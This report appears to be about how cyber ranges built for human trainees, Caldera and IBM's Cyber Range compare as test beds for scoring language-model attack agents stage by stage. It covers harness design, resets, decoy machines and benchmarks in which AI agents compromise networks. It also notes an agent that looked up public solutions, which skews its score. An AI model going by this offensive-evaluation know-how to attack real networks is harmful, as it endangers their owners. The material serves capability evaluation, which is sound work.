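# Cyber ranges built for human trainees, and stage-by-stage scoring of language models

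## Cyber ranges, attack stages and the claim to be tested

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers and services on which people practise or test attack and defence. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes a range as a copy of an organisation's local network, including its systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet that supplies web pages, email and background traffic. Participants can break things there legally and without harming working systems.

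Most ranges run on virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software on shared hardware. Some add physical equipment that is hard to reproduce in software, such as the controllers in a power plant. *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory study for the US Department of Defense, gives three reasons for not using the real network. Its owners may refuse access, damage may spread to critical infrastructure or irreplaceable equipment, and a live network is often too complex for an experimenter to isolate one cause from another.

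Military and government agencies were the main early users of cyber ranges, according to Finio and Downie in IBM's explainer *What is a cyber range?* Companies, universities and independent security researchers now use them too, to teach, rehearse incident response, try out security products and assess job candidates. Here, a trainee range means one intended for people who are learning or rehearsing.

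### The people in an exercise

Exercises divide participants and staff into colour-coded teams. *Cyber Ranges and Security Testbeds* (Yamin, Katt and Gkioulos, 2019) reviewed 100 papers from 2002 to 2018 and set out the usual roles. The red team attacks and the blue team defends. The white team designs the scenario, sets the rules and scoring criteria, plants the weaknesses and sometimes gives hints. The green team builds the infrastructure and repairs it when it crashes. Some exercises add a yellow team, whose members act as ordinary office users and generate legitimate traffic that an attacker can hide in.

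According to the technical manual for exercises from NÚKIB, the Czech national cyber security agency, the green team works closely with the red team because someone has to judge whether a system is under attack or has simply stopped working. The green team also checks that legitimate services stay available, which counts towards the score.

Most of the labour in an exercise comes before the attack begins. An exercise has five phases: preparation, dry run, execution, evaluation and repetition. Yamin and colleagues report that execution and evaluation take between a few hours and a few days, while preparation and the dry run often take up to months. *ScenarioForge* (2026), which describes a system that generates exercises with language models, lists the elements that exercise writers have to keep consistent: infrastructure, vulnerable components, network dependencies, participants' actions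 and the conditions for success. A range can therefore depend on people in two ways. It may need a person to play the attacker, or it may need staff to build and repair the range and judge the attacker's results.

Software already does some of the work of the green and red teams. The 2019 review has a category for "autonomous teams", which includes one tool that builds scenario environments in place of the green team and another that plays the red team. It reports growing interest in such teams from 2014. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer trend as a move from static training environments for human operators to programmable platforms that automate adversary emulation, the practice of replaying known attacker behaviour to test defences.

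### How a range differs from a capture-the-flag task

A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle with a hidden string in it, the flag, placed where only someone who has solved the puzzle should be able to read it. The participant submits a string and the grader compares the two:

score = 1 if the submitted string equals the flag, and 0 otherwise.

The check needs no judge and gives the same result every time, but it leaves out nearly everything a participant did along the way. A participant might break into a company's web server, map the network behind it, reach a second machine and get stuck one machine short of the database that holds the flag. That participant would score 0, the same as one who never typed a command.

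A range offers more to observe, because each of its many machines keeps logs and changes state as the attack proceeds. *Incalmo* (2025), a study of language models attacking networks of several machines, measures whether the attacker captured any critical asset and how many it captured. The second measure is finer than a single flag, but it still counts only captured assets and not the steps taken to reach them.

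The contrast is one of degree, because range organisers also use flags. NÚKIB suggests hiding flags in the machines as a training task for the red team, and the 2019 review describes flags and log analysis as the two common scoring methods. A range with one flag on every machine along the planned route (the sequence of weaknesses that its builders placed for the participant to find) would already give a rough record of progress, which a lone puzzle with one flag at the end cannot do.

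### Names for the stages of an attack

To say how far an attack got, a tester needs names for the places it can get to. The oldest scheme in common use is the cyber kill chain, which *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) gives as seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the harmful file or program.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
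4. Exploitation: using a weakness to make it run.
5. Installation: securing a lasting presence on the machine.
6. Command and control: opening a channel through which to direct the machine from outside.
7. Actions on objective: doing what the intruder came to do, such as copying data.

The list can measure how far an attack on one machine has progressed, but it is coarse where ranges are most interesting. It has no separate phase for exploring an internal network or for moving from one machine to the next.

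MITRE ATT&CK is a much more detailed public catalogue of attacker behaviour, which the US non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. It has three levels. The example below uses a technique that is also something most computer users do every day. The incident in the last row is invented.

| Level | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's goal | Discovery: finding out what a system contains |
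| Technique | The method | File and Directory Discovery (number T1083): looking through the folders |
| Procedure | One observed instance | An analyst's note that a certain intruder, in a certain incident, listed the folders on an office file server |

A technique's name describes an action, but not who performed it or whether it brought an intruder any closer to the goal. Barbieri and colleagues built a mock ransomware campaign with five malicious stages, including T1083, and mixed in three legitimate activities that resembled stages of the attack. Two simple detection programs caught all five malicious events but also flagged the three legitimate ones, so only five of the eight alarms were correct. A test that credited a stage whenever the matching technique appeared in a log would face the same ambiguity.

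The tactics do not form a fixed sequence either. *Reproducing ATT&CK Techniques and Lifecycles to Train Machine Learning Classifier* notes that version 16 of the catalogue has 14 tactics for company networks, and treats their numbering as the conventional order of an attack. That order is reasonable as a loose description but works poorly as a scale of measurement, because an intruder who reaches a second machine usually has to start discovery again, and many intrusions skip tactics altogether. The mock campaign above passes through five. An attacker at tactic nine has not necessarily come further than one at tactic seven. In this report, "stage" therefore means a phase of an attack with its own goal, such as reconnaissance or collection, and does not imply a position in a sequence.

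ATT&CK's machine-readable entries also lack the detail that software would need to replay a procedure automatically, according to earlier measurements cited by Barbieri and colleagues. Someone who builds a test from ATT&CK gets a shared vocabulary but still has to supply the machines, the weaknesses and the attack route.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text, so to act on a range it has to run in a loop with a program that executes its commands. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The model receives a goal and a description of its current situation, then replies with a command. The program runs the command on a machine inside the range and returns the output to the model, which then replies again. The loop ends when the agent reaches the objective, gives up or uses up its token budget, which is the limit on how much text it may read and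 write in one run.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the range, starts each run, records it, and restores the range to its original condition afterwards. In a staffed exercise, the green and white teams do much of this work, but a tester who wants to run the same attack fifty times cannot easily get their help for every run.

Any score therefore describes the agent, the range and the connection between them. Barbieri and colleagues, who study defending agents, write an evaluation as a tuple ⟨A, E, O, π, P⟩: the attack A, the environment E, the observations O that the environment exposes, the agent π and the rules P that it must obey. In their experiment, they held the attack fixed and changed only the format of the logs. They tested two detection programs, neither of which contained a language model. One identified the culprit behind every malicious event in two of the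 formats, but only 60% in a third, which splits a process and its network connection into separate rows. The other program rejoined the rows and scored 100%. An attacking agent reads command output instead of logs, but the same problem plausibly applies, so a poor result on a range built for people might mean that the model is a weak attacker or only that it could not read the screen.

### The claim

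Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SeCodePLT*, present a platform for testing the security of models that write code. One part asks models to attack a small simulated company network stage by stage. They posted the first version on 14 October 2024 and a revision on 18 September 2025, and the paper was accepted to the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In the revision, they write that MITRE's adversary-emulation platform Caldera and IBM's Cyber Range are "mainly designed to interact with humans rather than LLMs" (large language models). This remark does not appear in the related-work section of the first version.

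Nie and colleagues assert this in a clause without arguing for it. They cite Caldera's code repository and IBM's web page for its range, but nothing that compares either system when a model is operating it. Related-work sections normally give neighbouring projects only a line each. But this remark helps explain why a new test environment was worth building, and a reader could easily mistake it for an established finding.

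The claim is also vague. "Mainly designed" describes what the builders intended, whereas a tester wants to know what the system can do. The claim raises three separate questions: whether these systems need people, whether that need would stop a model from using them, and whether they lack a measure of progress through an attack. The answer to one doesn't necessarily settle the others. A range might need a dozen staff and still log every stage an attacker reaches, and a fully automatic one might record only the final result.

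The evidence on whether Caldera needs people is mixed. Barbieri and colleagues write that Caldera and similar platforms assume an operator who configures the target environment by hand and supplies details such as addresses and file paths. *Incalmo*, however, uses Caldera as a baseline attacker with no language model, and automated strategies choose its actions. Both accounts can be true if people handle the setup before the software attacks.

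An AI agent can in principle use a range designed for human trainees if the exercise runs through a command line, because the agent types commands and reads results much as a trainee does. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a commercial range from Hack The Box, a security-training company, that evaluates AI agents and human operators side by side, which shows that one range can serve both. It is weaker evidence about ranges that predate AI agents, because Hack The Box designed this one with agents in mind.

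General descriptions of cyber ranges suggest that they often measure progress. Finio and Downie write that ranges provide metrics and feedback on individual and team performance. *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies* (2025) includes progress among the things that a range monitors, and Yamin and colleagues describe scoring as a way to follow teams during an exercise. Yet only 26 of their 100 papers gave details of a scoring mechanism, while 94 gave details of scenarios. Papers may omit scoring that a range had, so this count doesn't show how many ranges lacked it.

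Performance and progress are different quantities. A trainee can earn marks for teamwork, for speed or for keeping a service online, and none of those marks shows which stage an attacker reached. An observer watching the trainee gives some of these marks. For any metric, Hwang and Bush ask whether different people would calculate the same value from the same results. An instructor's impression of the session would not pass that test, but a log of completed stages could, provided that its builders had defined each stage beforehand.

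## What Caldera and IBM's Cyber Range do, and which parts need people

Nie and colleagues list Caldera and IBM's Cyber Range as existing cyber ranges, but the two have little in common. Caldera is a program that attacks a network someone else supplies. IBM's Cyber Range is a set of rooms where IBM's staff put a client's employees through a simulated crisis. The claim that both mainly suit humans therefore has to be assessed separately for each.

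### Caldera, part by part

MITRE describes Caldera as a platform for running autonomous attack simulations, and lists manual red-team work and automated incident response as other uses. Its central server sends out instructions and collects the results. People can control the server through a web page, and other programs can control it through an API, a fixed set of requests that the server accepts. Plugins add most of the other features, including the library of attack actions.

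The server works through small programs installed on the target machines. MITRE calls them agents, but they contain no language model and only carry out instructions. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) also calls them implants, which avoids confusion with language-model agents. An implant normally contacts the server every 60 seconds, and more often during an attack. It collects an instruction, runs it and returns the output.

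An operator usually installs the first implant by hand. In MITRE's *Getting started*, the operator chooses a type of implant and the victim's operating system, checks the server's address, and runs a ready-made command on the victim machine. In this standard procedure, the simulated attack starts after the break-in, because the operator has already given Caldera a foothold. The attack can then spread, and Alford and colleagues describe new implants appearing on other machines as it compromises them.

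Each action in the library is called an ability. According to MITRE's *Basic Usage*, an ability must have a name, a description, an ATT&CK tactic and technique, and instructions for at least one operating system. It may also have a parser, which extracts useful details from its output. If one ability finds the location of a sensitive file, the parser stores that location as a "fact", which a later ability can use to copy the file. This lets an attack partly adapt to its target without human help. The operator can also supply facts at the start.

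An adversary profile is a list of abilities that represents one kind of attacker. The planner determines which abilities to run and when. MITRE's *Learning the terminology* describes three planners that come with Caldera. One works through the profile in order, another runs every ability it can at once, and the third groups the abilities by ATT&CK tactic.

None of these planners reasons towards a goal. According to Alford and colleagues, earlier versions of Caldera had one that did, but it needed a formal description of what each ability requires and changes, and MITRE was adding abilities faster than it could write those descriptions. The 2022 planners keep going until they have run the whole profile. Alford and colleagues warn that decoys such as fake credentials would easily mislead such a planner, because it would keep trying them until none were left.

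An operation is one run of a profile against a group of implants. The operator can choose manual mode, where a person approves or discards each command, or autonomous mode, where commands run without review. In the security conference talk *CALDERA Automating Adversary Emulation*, Miller (2017) said that Caldera stops by itself when it has used everything in its toolkit, then reports what it did and resets the infected machines.

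This reset undoes only the changes Caldera itself made, and only where an ability's author included a cleanup instruction to reverse them. Caldera runs these instructions in reverse order after the operation. If an attack happened to crash a database, the database would probably stay down, so the harness still has to restore the whole network.

| Part | What it does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
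| Target network | Provides the machines to attack | Builds it, since Caldera does not include one |
| Server | Sends instructions and collects results | Installs and configures it |
| Implants | Run the instructions on the target machines | Usually installs the first one |
| Abilities and profile | Define what the simulated attacker can do | Writes or selects them beforehand |
| Planner | Picks the next ability | Nothing in autonomous mode |
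| Cleanup | Reverses the changes that abilities made | Nothing during the run |
| Log | Records each action and its result | Decides what the record means |

Alford and colleagues describe the aim as moving staff from "in-the-loop to on-the-loop", so they supervise the attack without having to approve each action. The task in the first row of the table still requires the most work from people. Barbieri and colleagues cite measurements showing that public threat reports rarely give the exact version of the software involved, so an analyst has to fill in the missing details before anyone can build a matching target.

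Caldera is also moving from MITRE, where it began, to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. It entered the foundation's incubator on 19 December 2025, according to the foundation's *Caldera Project Incubation Status*. In the April 2026 entry of the foundation's *Caldera* (2026), a collection of board minutes, one of the project's mentors complained that the team would not use the mailing lists and suggested that Apache might consider retiring the project. By June the code and website had moved, but the team had yet to make a first release under Apache. Barbieri and colleagues call the software Apache Caldera, while its documentation still calls the same program MITRE Caldera.

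### What Caldera's log records

After an operation, a Caldera user can download a detailed report of the attack. According to MITRE's *Operation Results*, the report gives the command, time, status code, and ATT&CK tactic and technique for every action. It also lists the abilities that Caldera skipped and the reason for each, such as a mismatch with the machine's operating system.

In MITRE's sample report, Caldera spends about eight minutes running a profile called Thief, which is designed to steal sensitive files. Caldera creates a folder for the stolen files, searches for three types of file, and tries to copy what it found. The first copy fails because the machine cannot find the file, and the log marks that action with a 1. The log marks the next two copies with a 0 because they succeed. Caldera then compresses the folder, which is the fourth of the profile's five abilities.

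It is harder to tell from the log which stage the attack reached. The sample lists the compression under the tactic "exfiltration" (getting data out of the network), but the compressed folder is still on the victim's machine at that point. The ability's author chose the tactic label, and the status code shows whether the command ran without an error. Neither confirms that the attacker achieved the stage's goal.

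The report also has a field for overall progress, which reads 0 per cent in the sample even though most of the actions succeeded. This is because the operator kept the default objective, which MITRE designed to run forever, so no operation can complete it. Someone has to define a different objective before the percentage is meaningful.

Caldera records more detail than final success or failure, and its record already uses ATT&CK's vocabulary. A tester could turn that record into a stage-by-stage score by adding a check for each stage, such as confirming that a planted file had reached the attacker's server.

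### How Caldera performed by itself

*Incalmo* reports a test in which Caldera attacked unfamiliar networks without a language model. The researchers ran it on ten networks from their benchmark, whose networks have 22 to 50 machines. Caldera had over 1,000 actions and several strategies available, some based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The researchers reported results only for the most exhaustive strategy because the others made no progress.

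That strategy did little better. According to the written findings, only one attacker, built on language models, got any data out, so Caldera apparently captured none of the critical assets. Caldera often targeted the machine it was supposed to launch attacks from.

This mistake probably has something to do with where the attack started. Caldera's standard procedure puts the first implant on a victim machine, and many abilities examine or alter whichever machine the implant is on. In *Incalmo*, the attack started from the attacker's own computer, so those abilities would have acted on the wrong machine. The result is good evidence that Caldera's stock strategies cannot break into a network from outside and move through it, but weaker evidence about how Caldera performs from a foothold inside, which is the documented way to use it.

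The same researchers then reused Caldera's code for infecting machines and sending them commands in their own system, where a language model planned the attack. That system captured critical assets in most of the benchmark's networks. It did not use Caldera's planners or log, but it shows that at least the reused code works under a language model's direction.

The claim is therefore mostly wrong about Caldera. Caldera isn't a cyber range, since it has no network of its own. It also isn't mainly for interacting with humans, because *Getting started* calls autonomous attacks its original use. Perry, who proposed the project to Apache, described it as "automation-first". The documentation's section on artificial intelligence research explains how to test decision-making algorithms against simulated implants. Alford and colleagues also mention a training framework for reinforcement learning that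 outside researchers had built on Caldera by 2021, three years before the first version of *SeCodePLT*.

Caldera does not come with a vulnerable network, a task description for a language model or a check on each stage, all of which Nie and colleagues needed. A model that replaced Caldera's planner would choose from ready-made actions, so this would test whether it can plan an attack but not whether it can work out the commands itself.

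### IBM's Cyber Range

IBM opened its first commercial range in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 2016, according to Dark Reading's *IBM Builds 'SOC on Wheels' to Drive Cybersecurity Training*. IBM now lists facilities in Cambridge, Washington and Ottawa, and also runs exercises online and at clients' offices. IBM says over 17,000 business leaders have taken part since 2016.

The main room of IBM's range imitates a security operations centre, the office from which a company's security staff watch its networks. IT Brew's *IBM X-Force has opened a cyber range in DC* (2024) describes a tour of the Washington site, where IBM showed visitors wall-sized screens, dozens of terminals, areas that could stand in for board rooms, a station for industrial equipment and a hands-on lab. In one scenario, facial recognition scanners failed at airports, causing hours-long queues. Participants had to take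 the first phone call, consult their plan for keeping the business running, and draft a public statement as media coverage grew.

An exercise like this is built around scripted events called injects, such as a phone call, a news report or a new failure. IBM's staff write them to suit the client. Troy Bettencourt, who led IBM's incident response practice, told IT Brew that the exercise "isn't about testing your technology, it's about testing your processes." IBM can copy a client's entire computer environment for an exercise, but he said few clients want to pay for that.

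IBM launched a mobile version of its Cyber Range in October 2018, as Via Satellite's *IBM Puts New Cybersecurity Operations Center on Wheels* (2018) reported. It fits into a 23-ton trailer with room for 24 people. According to Security Intelligence, IBM's security blog, the trailer has its own generator and enough storage to run a whole simulated IT environment.

IT Pro's *IBM’s cyber security crash course brings out the very worst in you* describes a shortened exercise that its reporter took part in when the trailer visited London in January 2019. The participants, all journalists, played staff at an invented financial company called Bane and Ox. Their goal was to stop reporters finding out about a breach and to save the security chief's job, according to IT Pro's *IBM bolsters business defences with intense cyber security training facility*.

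The exercise began with a phone call from a role-player posing as a journalist, who asked about leaked customer data. The participating reporter's teammate blurted out a denial before checking whether the story was true. IBM's staff discussed the mistake with the group, and after about ten calm minutes, all the teams' phones began ringing. The callers gave conflicting information, and some employees of the invented company were trapped in a lift. When the participants became confused, the staff told them to elect a leader. The exercise ended when the fictional journalists had enough to publish.

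In that account, the role-players and staff supply most of what the participants respond to. A language model could take part in some form, since software can turn a phone call into text and a written reply into speech. But IBM's web page and brochure don't describe a programmable interface through which a model could receive events and send back decisions, so a tester would have to build one.

Repeating the exercise under identical conditions would be harder still. Even if the computers were reset, role-players would respond to whatever the participants said, and staff would intervene when they thought a team needed help. IBM told the journalists about a hospital team that kept ignoring the person in the lift, even after staff tried to alert it to the danger.

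Software couldn't read the outcome either. IBM's brochure *You're under attack. Now live the response* describes an exercise called Cyber Wargame, in which advisers watch the team and score it against key performance indicators (measures chosen in advance). The longer sessions also include assessment and reflection. This format suits a company that wants to know why its lawyers and engineers failed to talk to each other. These scores pass Hwang and Bush's test for a metric only if two advisers would give the same number.

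Even if a tester solved all these problems, IBM's main exercises would not measure how well participants can attack a network. Participants respond to an attack that advances according to the scenario, so how far it gets is no measure of their own attacking ability. In one exercise in the brochure, participants instead join a hacking crew to steal data, but that exercise ends in an escape room.

IBM also runs events that would suit software much better. Moore and Clarke's *Inside the IBM X-Force Command advanced persistent threat CTF competition* describes a contest in Dublin in November 2017, where 48 people in 12 teams spent six hours attacking vulnerable servers and defending the ones they had captured. The servers reported to a central logging system, and a scoreboard showed the state of the game live. Contestants could bring their own automation, and many wrote scripts on the day. An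 AI agent connected to that network would have needed little beyond what the human teams already had.

Nie and colleagues are right about IBM's crisis exercises, and "mainly designed to interact with humans" is, if anything, an understatement. The claim does not extend to everything IBM has run under the X-Force Command name. IBM has since brought AI into the crisis exercises too, but as part of the preparation. IBM's *Cyber training at the new speed of attack* describes using AI to help simulate an attack on a client. IBM staff then turn the findings into an exercise for the client's technical teams and executives.

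### How ranges score trainees

Some trainee ranges measure progress through an attack, although IBM's crisis exercises could suggest that none do. Nie and colleagues' remark does not rule this out. Ranges score people in several ways, and some of these reveal much more about the attack than others.

| Method | What it measures | What it shows about the attacker's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | How many a participant recovers | A rough position, if the flags lie along the route |
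| Service availability | The share of time that services stay up | Very little |
| Time in control | How long a team holds each machine | Which machines fell, but not what happened on them |
| Time to detect and respond | The defenders' speed | Nothing, unless the range also records when each stage began |
| Instructor judgement | Whatever the instructor looks for | Depends on the instructor's criteria |
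| Attack graph | Which states on a map of the attack a participant reached | A detailed position |

Service availability is simple to calculate. If a website is down for 18 minutes of a six-hour exercise, its availability is 95 per cent. But an intruder may copy the customer database without interrupting the website, and the defenders would then score 100 per cent for availability despite the theft.

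The Dublin contest scored teams on time in control, with points for every minute that a team held a server. If every server was worth the same number of points per minute, a team that held three servers for 20 minutes would earn as much as one that held a single server for an hour, even though those are quite different attacks.

Speed is a natural measure for defenders. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) lists a shorter time to identify and stop an attack as a benefit of training several teams together. Suppose an intruder breaks in at 10:00, reaches a second machine at 10:20 and plans to copy the data at 10:50. The defenders notice at 10:30 and cut off access at 10:45. They took 30 minutes to detect the attack and another 15 to respond, which saved the data. If the intruder had worked twice as fast, the same response would have been too late, because the data would have been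 copied at 10:25, before the defenders noticed anything. To tell these cases apart, the range has to record when each stage of the attack began. Caldera logs the time of every action, so a range that uses it as the attacker already has most of that record.

Ranges for courses often also have a learning management system, which Finio and Downie say tracks participants' progress and handles assessments. Progress here can mean how much of the course someone has finished, so a student who has completed four of five lessons has not necessarily reached the fourth stage of an exercise.

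Researchers have also tried to reduce instructors' role in scoring. In 2020, Andreolini and colleagues published a framework for evaluating trainees' performance in range exercises. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) cites this framework and addresses the automatic scoring of defending teams. It also cites work on attack–defence trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal and the measures that would block each one.

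An attack graph, a related kind of diagram, comes closest to a stage-by-stage score. Each point is a state the attacker can reach, such as control of the web server or possession of a password, and each line is an action that leads from one state to another. A participant's position is the set of states reached so far. Because the graph can include more than one route, participants can get credit for finding a different way in, as long as the graph's author thought of it beforehand.

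*Incalmo* used a graph of this kind to work out why language models failed. The researchers wrote a reference solution for each network and defined a task as a series of commands that reaches a state on the graph. They then read the logs by hand and judged whether each task was relevant and whether the attacker had carried it out correctly. This took so much work that they examined only the best-performing of the existing systems in depth. The method is precise, but scoring hundreds of runs with it would require automating the log reading.

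Keeping logs and resetting machines are fairly common in ranges for people. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) proposes a scale for comparing ranges and counts logging and reset procedures among the signs of good security and isolation. A range needs a full audit record to get the top mark on that criterion.

A range can collect information about attack stages without using it in the score. At the Dublin contest, the logging system's dashboard showed attempts to guess passwords and to gain higher privileges on a machine, both of which correspond to ATT&CK tactics. Organisers used the system to watch for cheating, and passers-by could follow the contest on the dashboard. Teams earned points for captured servers based only on how long they held them. To produce a rough stage-by-stage score, IBM would have had to separate the successful attempts from the failed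 ones and match each attempt to a team.

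## What must change before a language model can be tested in a range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that none of the cyber ranges available to it quite fitted its purpose. Ghanem (2025) explained why in a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. AISI often has only a short time with a new model before its release, so it chose early on to rely on tests that software can run and grade. It began with capture-the-flag tasks. These were easy to grade, but most used a handful of Linux machines on a flat network, where every machine can reach every other. They seldom contained false leads or any security monitoring.

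Ghanem wanted to know whether a model could explore something like a company's network, give up on a route that led nowhere, and use what it learned on one machine to get into another, without setting off alarms. Ghanem thinks training people is probably the largest market for cyber ranges, and training ranges looked like a good place to start. But they often have "artificially narrow action spaces", meaning a participant has few sensible things to try. A range may be built to demonstrate one weakness and contain little that could confuse the participant.

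Leaving out machines that lead nowhere makes sense for a lesson, but it removes much of the difficulty that a tester wants to measure. Suppose a training network has three machines with one weakness each. A model that attacks whatever it sees first will do well there. If the same three machines sit among 17 that lead nowhere, the model has to decide which ones to work on, and its score on the small network is weak evidence of how well it will choose.

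Other ranges' builders designed them for older kinds of AI, either the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s or scripted tools that follow a set procedure. Ghanem says that language-model agents struggle with different things, mostly the realistic detail that such ranges leave out. He suggests that better ranges are scarce because the people who could build a convincing copy of a company's network are busy defending real ones.

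Ghanem criticizes what the ranges contain, but does not say that a model would be unable to operate them. His account supports Nie and colleagues' view that existing ranges suit people better than models, though for a different reason than their wording suggests.

### The interface and the people around it

Some trainee ranges show each machine as a graphical console, a picture of its desktop that the trainee controls with a mouse. This is convenient for people, but a model's score would then depend partly on how well it reads screenshots and clicks on the right things. A model that understood the attack but kept missing a button would be scored as a weak attacker. The usual remedy is to give the model its own machine inside the range, with a command line.

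Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran language model agents on CYBER RANGES, a commercial platform that runs exercises for military, government and corporate clients. They added two machines to each exercise, one for an attacking agent and one for a defending agent. They changed those machines only by setting an administrator password and allowing administrators to log in remotely. In one exercise, the attacking agent took over 11 of the 13 machines it discovered. So at least one platform for human exercises could host a language model with little modification, although three of the researchers work for the company behind it and could presumably get help that an outsider would not.

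The same researchers had more trouble with Hack The Box's training labs, which do not let customers inspect the machines from within or install their own software. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a lab called Dante, which has 27 flags. Eight of the runs ended with at most one flag because the connection dropped or a tool hung. The best run captured eight flags, so the average over all ten was at most 2.4, which would badly understate what the model could do on a working connection. A trainee would reconnect and carry on, but an unattended program may record the interruption as a failed attack. The harness therefore has to log why each run ended, so that the tester can repeat those that failed for technical reasons.

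People inside the exercise are harder to replace. In an exercise like IBM's, a hint from staff could get a stuck model moving again, and the score would then partly reflect that person's help. AISI sometimes deliberately has an expert steer a model through a hard task to learn how close the model is to solving it, but Ghanem treats the result as qualitative.

Scored tests usually solve this by fixing everything the model will be told before the run starts. Hack The Box attaches a hint to each flag, for example, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues withheld them all. They still needed an operator, who sent the word "continue" when the agent stopped and waited for instructions, as it sometimes did during long sessions. This message gave the agent no tactical help, but the researchers did not measure how often the operator sent it, so it is unclear how far the agent would have got by itself.

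### Resets and repeated runs

Staff can restore a range by hand if each group of trainees uses it once. In a test with many runs, a slow or incomplete reset may leave one participant's work behind for the next. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, one AI model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. A comparison of the two would have overstated the later model's ability. Creating a fresh copy of the target for every run and deleting it afterwards prevents this problem.

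A staffed exercise also tends to run once at a time, because it needs the whole team and all the machines. A tester needs many identical runs, since the same model can behave differently each time. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the standard error of its measured success rate over *n* independent runs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 points with a hundred. If one model succeeded in four runs out of ten and another in six, the difference could easily be luck.

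*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to attack the same vulnerable service. In one, it used a standard attack toolkit and failed. In the other, it wrote its own attack program and took over the machine.

To test a language model many times quickly, evaluators need to run many copies of the range in parallel. A hundred four-hour runs would take almost 17 days on a range that hosts one exercise at a time, but only four hours on a hundred copies. The copies have to be isolated from each other, or one agent might crash a server or lock an account that another agent needs.

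### Published solutions and human judgement

People often publish their solutions to security puzzles. A model may have read one during training or may find one online during the test, and in either case the score no longer shows whether the model could have worked out the attack itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues discounted five of the 19 flags from one run on Dante because the agent had looked up public solutions.

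Testers can keep the range private, restrict internet access and check the agent's transcript for signs of copying. If the range is private, however, outsiders cannot repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. Liu and colleagues published their ranges and tools, which makes their results easier to check, but developers of later models may train on the material, deliberately or by accident.

The last obstacle is that only an instructor can judge some outcomes, as in IBM's crisis exercises. Even if instructors agreed on their marks, they would not have time to grade hundreds of runs. Testers therefore need to choose outcomes that software can confirm. Ghanem suggests checking whether data left the network, or whether the agent affected a simulated industrial controller. Some things that matter in a human exercise, such as whether a press statement was wise, have no obvious automated check,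 so a tester who automates the grading usually has to drop them.

### How testers rebuilt ranges

AISI built its new ranges from virtual machines on powerful dedicated servers. Virtual machines let it run almost any operating system and arrange the network however it liked. The main alternative was containers, lighter packages that share their host computer's operating system. Containers start quickly and work well for capture-the-flag tasks. AISI considered adding software to separate them into a more realistic network, but Ghanem said it would still have been difficult to include Windows machines or proper security monitoring. At that time, the attacker started inside the network, so AISI's ranges did not test whether a model could trick an employee into letting it in.

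Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China used containers for AgentCyberRange despite the warning about them. It has eight ranges with 156 internal machines, of which only 43 are on a planned attack route. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services. A typical range has about 20 machines, with three to six on the route, so an agent can easily waste time on the others. This addresses Ghanem's complaint about the lack of false leads. However, the ranges contain no Windows domain attacks, which fits the warning about containers.

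In some ranges, certain machines restart periodically, so an agent that has broken in needs a way to return. Some machines run security software that removes suspicious files, and in some ranges a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scanning. One planned route requires the agent to search a company wiki for a password, use it to open a code repository, and read the code to find a weakness in another application. This is close to what Ghanem wanted, because the agent must use information from one machine on another.

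The harness for AgentCyberRange is called Cage, and each of its four parts removes work that staff would otherwise do.

| Part of Cage | What it does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adapters | Start different agents through one common interface | Each agent would otherwise need its own special connection |
| Agent manager | Runs each attempt in its own container and records the model's messages and the reason the attempt ended | A technical failure can look like a failed attack |
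| Benchmark manager | Creates a separate target for each attempt, checks that it is ready and cleans up afterwards | Attempts can interfere with each other |
| Verifier | Checks each machine for a file that the agent was told to leave there after taking control | An instructor would otherwise have to judge the result |

Even with automation, testers make choices that affect the score. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues excluded those attempts from its success rate. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals as failures. Excluding refusals gives a better estimate of what the model can do, while counting them as failures gives a better estimate of what it will do when asked. Comparing the two sets of scores without accounting for this difference could be misleading.

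Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, took part in building AgentCyberRange. Jiang and colleagues tried to automate that work with RangeFactory, which joins separate vulnerable programs into networks:

1. An AI agent attacks each program by itself, and the system records what access the attack requires and what access it provides. This worked for 239 of 257 programs.
2. Software places three of these programs on a network template, so that each attack provides what the next one needs. If an attack only lets the intruder read files, for instance, it cannot precede one that requires running commands. The software examined 23,789 proposed combinations and kept 1,840 candidate ranges.
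3. Another agent receives instructions for the individual attacks and tries to carry out the whole route. The system keeps the range only if this agent reaches all three hidden objectives in order. This left 1,148 ranges, or 62.4 per cent of the candidates.

The 1,148 ranges consist of 287 attack routes, each in four versions with different numbers of surrounding machines. Setting up a candidate and trying the route for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average, so doing this for all 1,840 candidates one after another would take about 500 hours, or three weeks. Preparing a single exercise for people often takes months, although it is usually far more elaborate than one of these ranges.

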